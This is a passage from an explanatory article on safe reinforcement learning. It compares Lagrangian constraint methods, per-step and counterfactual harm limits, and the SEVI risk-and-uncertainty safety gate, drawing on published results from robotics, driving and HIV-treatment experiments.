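where λ (lambda) is called the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − d))

The penalty multiplier grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks while the agent stays below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

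Suppose the designer of the delivery robot accepts a fall on one trip in 20, so d = 0.05, and sets α = 1. Apart from a term that is the same for both routes, the shortcut scores 0.81 − 0.1λ and the detour scores 0.729, so the robot switches to the detour once λ exceeds 0.81. λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 per batch, so the robot takes the shortcut for the first 17 batches. λ is then 0.85, and the robot takes the detour. This lowers λ to 0.8, so the robot returns to the shortcut. It keeps alternating between the two routes, and its average risk from then on is exactly 0.05.

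The robot met the limit on average, but only after breaking it for 17 batches, and it never settled on a route. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) showed that such oscillation leads agents to violate constraints during training. Its multiplier also responds to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and how fast the cost is changing. However, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. Starting with a large λ would prevent some early violations, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that the agent may then learn too slowly.

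The advantage of a limit over a fixed penalty is that the designer states how much harm is acceptable instead of guessing a weight. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the two approaches on DroneCircle, a simulated drone task. With five fixed weights, the cost was 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0 and 0 times the limit. Policies trained with small weights exceeded the limit, while those trained with large weights gave up reward unnecessarily. A method that adapted the weight during training had a cost of 0.23 times the limit and a better balance between cost and reward.

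### Total cost and cost at each step

A limit on expected total cost permits bad episodes if enough others are good, as with Tetteh and Fleming's robots. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven kinds of constraint, one of which requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode, with probability 1. *Saute RL* enforces this by adding the remaining budget to the state. For example, if a robot may bump into things three times per trip, its state after two bumps includes the fact that it has one left.

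The table shows results during training on Car Goal, where a simulated car has to reach a goal without touching hazards.

| Method | Mean return | Mean cost | Cost, 90th percentile | Cost, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Multiplier on average cost | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| Stooke and colleagues' multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Multiplier on the CVaR of cost | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
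| Budget in the state (*Saute RL*) | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the budget to the state reduced the mean cost by 99% and the return by 5%. The remaining cost came from at most one episode in a hundred, so those episodes must have had an average cost of at least 22. These high-cost episodes occurred despite a theoretical guarantee with probability 1.

Even a limit on each episode's total cost allows a large cost on one step if the other costs are low. If an episode of four steps has a budget of 0.4, costs of 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 stay within it. A limit of 0.1 on each step doesn't allow this, because the last step exceeds it by 0.3. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) adds up such excesses without letting steps below the limit cancel them. This suits harms like collisions, where earlier careful driving doesn't make up for hitting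 someone. A limit on the total is more natural for harms that build up, such as radiation exposure.

A step-by-step limit is also harder to enforce with one multiplier, because the same penalty applies in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes an agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. They train a network that gives each state its own multiplier. Such networks tend to oscillate even more than a single multiplier, because changing the multiplier for one state also changes it for neighboring states. They report that penalizing the squared violation and giving the network a fixed target to learn made training more stable and improved both safety and return.

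### Harm compared with what would have happened

Some violations are unavoidable. If a car starts an episode sliding towards a wall, no policy can prevent the crash, and penalizing the agent for it makes the multiplier grow without limit. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, therefore penalize only the damage that the agent adds compared with a default policy, such as braking as hard as possible:

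harm = max(0, violation under the agent's policy − violation under the default policy)

A violation here is the worst breach of the constraint from that point on, or 0 if there is no breach. If the car hits the wall with a severity of 5 and braking would have reduced this to 4, the harm is 1. The harm is 5 if braking would have stopped the car in time, and 0 if it would have made no difference.

The agent and the default policy have to be compared under the same conditions. Suppose half the roads are icy, the default policy causes a violation of 4 on icy roads and none on dry ones, and the agent does the reverse. Both average 2, so comparing the averages shows no harm. But on every dry road the agent causes a violation of 4 that the default would have avoided, so its average harm across all roads is 2.

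To make this comparison, Vaskov and colleagues return the simulation to a state the agent visited and run the default policy from there for four or five steps with the same random disturbances. They use a learned estimate for later steps. They tested the method on a rover in a U-shaped corridor with unknown road friction and on a truck parking a trailer. For each task, they started 20,000 agents in random states, including some from which the default policy could not avoid a violation.

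| Constraint | Rover: success | Rover: chance of harm | Truck: success | Truck: chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method that counts violations | 95% | 6% | 90% | 18% |
| Violate no more often than the default, on average | 97% | 4% | 92% | 19% |
| No harm, measured by size | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| No harm, measured by probability | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

A harm constraint did best on both tasks, but the better version differed between them. Vaskov and colleagues explain that the truck can avoid harm only by braking at exactly full strength, which a policy that picks its actions partly at random rarely does. Under a constraint on the size of the harm, such a policy still benefits from braking almost hard enough. Their experiments needed a simulator they could rewind and a hand-designed default policy.

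The choice of default largely determines what counts as harm. For the robot carrying an urgent drug, waiting is harmful if the default is to deliver the drug, but harmless by definition if the default is to wait, however ill the patient becomes.

### Surgery or medication

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to patients. Their harm rate is the probability that a patient does worse under the chosen treatment than under a reference treatment:

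harm rate = Pr(outcome under chosen treatment < outcome under reference treatment)

In their example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but surgery is worse than medication in half the cases. Using surgery only for the first decision lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate from one half to one quarter. Their method subtracts β times the harm rate from each outcome and then trains as usual. They show that, for a suitable β, this is equivalent to limiting the harm rate.

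The harm rate depends on how one person's outcomes under two treatments are related, which no dataset contains because each patient is observed under only one of them. Li and colleagues therefore assume a correlation and try several values. Suppose surgery is better than the alternative by 1 on average, and outcomes under each treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The same records are consistent with a correlation of 0, where surgery harms 36% of patients, a correlation of 0.9, where it harms 13%, and a perfect correlation, where it harms nobody.

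They tested the method on monthly records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over five years. With a correlation of 0, the results were:

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38% |
| Trained on outcomes only | 6.06 | 27% |
| Harm penalty, β = 3 | 5.32 | 12% |
| Harm penalty, β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

The penalty with β = 3 more than halved the harm rate and lowered the outcome by 12%. These are estimates from reweighted records, and they use the same harm formula that training penalized. The figures for the policies without a penalty are also the same for every assumed correlation, although the formula implies that their harm rates should change with it.

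### What the designer has to know beforehand

All of these methods need somebody to define the cost. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, consider it even harder to find out how bad people think each outcome would be than to list the outcomes. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tries to fill some of the gaps with a model that scores images against a text prompt describing what should not happen. The multiplier can then rise even when the measured cost is within the limit. The prompt needs less detail than a list of error states, but someone still has to write it, and the score only supplements the measured cost.

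The agent also has to find out which actions are harmful, often by taking them. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) compared a new method with three standard ones on a task with hazards to avoid. Only the new method made no unsafe mistakes while learning. But its agent had sensor readings of the distance to each hazard, so it could recognize a hazard before touching it.

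Zuo and colleagues note that earlier guarantees of safety at every step relied on actions or policies already known to be safe. Without such actions or policies, their method can only limit how much violation accumulates. In the worst case, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes bring about ten times as much violation. The average per episode falls, but the first violation could still destroy the robot.

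### Whether avoiding accidents is just competence

One argument in AI safety is that avoiding accidents is mostly a matter of capability. If an accident is a failure that the agent itself didn't intend, then an agent that is better at reaching its goals will have fewer accidents, and developers will work on making agents more capable anyway. Exploration during training is the exception, because an agent that maximizes reward in the current episode has no reason to try an action that lowers that reward so that it can do better in later episodes. The training method has to encourage such experiments, and on this view safe exploration research should make them less damaging.

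Some evidence supports this. The HIV policy trained only on outcomes had better outcomes than the recorded treatment and harmed fewer patients. Tetteh and Fleming's agents often failed to keep their worst episodes safe because they couldn't reliably complete the task safely.

But the HIV example is a favorable case, because harm there means a worse result on the outcome that the policy maximizes. Even there, the harm penalty reduced harm much further by giving up some of that outcome. On Car Goal, the agent with the highest return also had the highest mean cost. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning methods, found that one family of methods kept its reward close to that of unconstrained agents but became less safe on complex tasks. The agent that let Geibel and Wysotzki's tank overflow was competent at the task its reward defined.

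The argument therefore works for harms that the agent's goal includes. An engineer would call the overflow an accident, but the agent did what its designers trained it to do, and a more capable agent would do the same.

### Uncertainty about harm

Uncertainty still matters when harm is measured directly, because the estimate of harm can be wrong. Engineers have long designed for this possibility. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown or imprecise. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the analysis, lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved, and the money could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and leaving them out would then be disastrous.

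Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sorted 24 safety principles into four groups: removing hazards from the design, adding reserves of strength, making sure failures are safe, and using procedures such as audits. They argue that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain important aspects of these methods. For example, engineers make a bridge twice as strong as its expected load requires partly because their theory of how bridges fail may be incomplete.

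This work builds on a definition of safety that Varshney (2016) brought into machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*: the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. An unwanted outcome is harmful only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that where no outcome is that severe, safety doesn't require reducing uncertainty.

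Definitions based on low variance, small TD errors or familiarity leave out the word "harmful", which Varshney's definition includes. Under that definition, the frozen cells are not a safety problem, however noisy their rewards are.

The definition provides no way to recognize a harm nobody has thought of, but an agent can at least report how well its experience supports its estimate of a known harm.

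### Combining risk and uncertainty in SEVI

Shithil and Liu's SEVI, the safety system with an evidential network, does this. The network predicts the discounted probability that an action will lead to a safety violation, with a learning target similar to the one for ordinary values:

target = 1 if the action causes a violation, otherwise γ × predicted risk at the next step

It also outputs its epistemic uncertainty about that prediction. Before the robot carries out an action, a gate checks whether either number exceeds its threshold. If so, a recovery policy takes over until the proposed actions pass again. On the hardware task the thresholds are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, so the robot may carry out an action with a risk of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, but not one with the same risk and an uncertainty of 0.6. The task's reward stays the same.

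For each task, the recovery policy learns from 150 to 200 recordings of a person steering the robot away from a near failure. Its objective is to lower the predicted risk, not the uncertainty.

Shithil and Liu tested the system on three tasks:

- **Blocks (simulated):** An arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one.
- **Nut (simulated):** An arm carries a square nut to a peg. Dropping it, moving it out of reach or jamming it counts as unsafe.
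- **USB (real):** An arm plugs a USB connector into a slot without pressing too hard or touching forbidden parts of a motherboard.

The table gives the success rate after training, with the number of unsafe events during training in brackets. The figures are averages over five runs for the simulated tasks and three for the real one.

| Method | Blocks | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, no safety filter | 67% (270) | 52% (450) | 71% (56) |
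| SAC, no safety filter | 63% (298) | 49% (467) | 61% (49) |
| SAC with a cost penalty | 71% (281) | 55% (410) | 70% (37) |
| Earlier recovery method | 75% (220) | 61% (358) | 68% (35) |
| SEVI, risk only | 77% (234) | 63% (360) | 66% (32) |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 81% (154) | 67% (310) | 83% (15) |

Adding uncertainty to the gate reduced unsafe events by 34% on blocks, 14% on the nut and 53% on USB, and it raised success on all three tasks. Across the tasks, the combined gate had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than a gate using risk alone and 31.1% fewer than one using uncertainty alone, which implies that uncertainty alone allowed about 11% more than risk alone. Uncertainty was therefore more useful as a check on the harm estimate than as a substitute for it. The totals mostly reflect the simulated tasks, which had far more unsafe events than the real one.

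The results also bear on the competence argument. On the USB task, SERL and SAC with a cost penalty succeeded about equally often, but SERL had 50% more unsafe events.

Part of the combined gate's improvement over the risk-only gate could come from stepping in more often, since with the same thresholds it blocks every action the risk-only gate would block, and some others too. A risk-only gate with a lower threshold would have tested this. Kahn and colleagues ran a control of this kind when they replaced their drone's uncertainty with a constant. The higher success rates suggest that SEVI's extra interventions were well placed, but they don't show that a stricter risk-only gate would have done worse.

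The hardware evidence covers one task on one arm, with three sessions of three hours per method. The drop from 32 unsafe events to 15 is large compared with the standard deviations between sessions, which were 5 and 4. Shithil and Liu found similar improvements with two recovery movements, one for backing away from contact and one for getting unstuck. But 15 events in three hours is one every 12 minutes, which would be too many if each one broke a motherboard.

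SEVI also requires people to define harm and the robot to experience it. On the real robot, people marked the moment of each failure by hand, and the researchers set the thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts per task. In a separate test, uncertainty about one way of getting stuck fell as the network trained on 20, 100 and then 200 recordings of that failure. This is how epistemic uncertainty should behave, but the robot had to get stuck many times to produce the recordings.

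Shithil and Liu tested distribution shift separately from the robot's learning, by adding distracting objects and rearranging cables. In familiar conditions, the network detected 82% of unsafe USB attempts and correctly passed 86% of safe ones. After the shift, it passed 91% of safe attempts but detected only 57% of unsafe ones, compared with 43% for an ensemble. Shithil and Liu offer no guarantee against violations.
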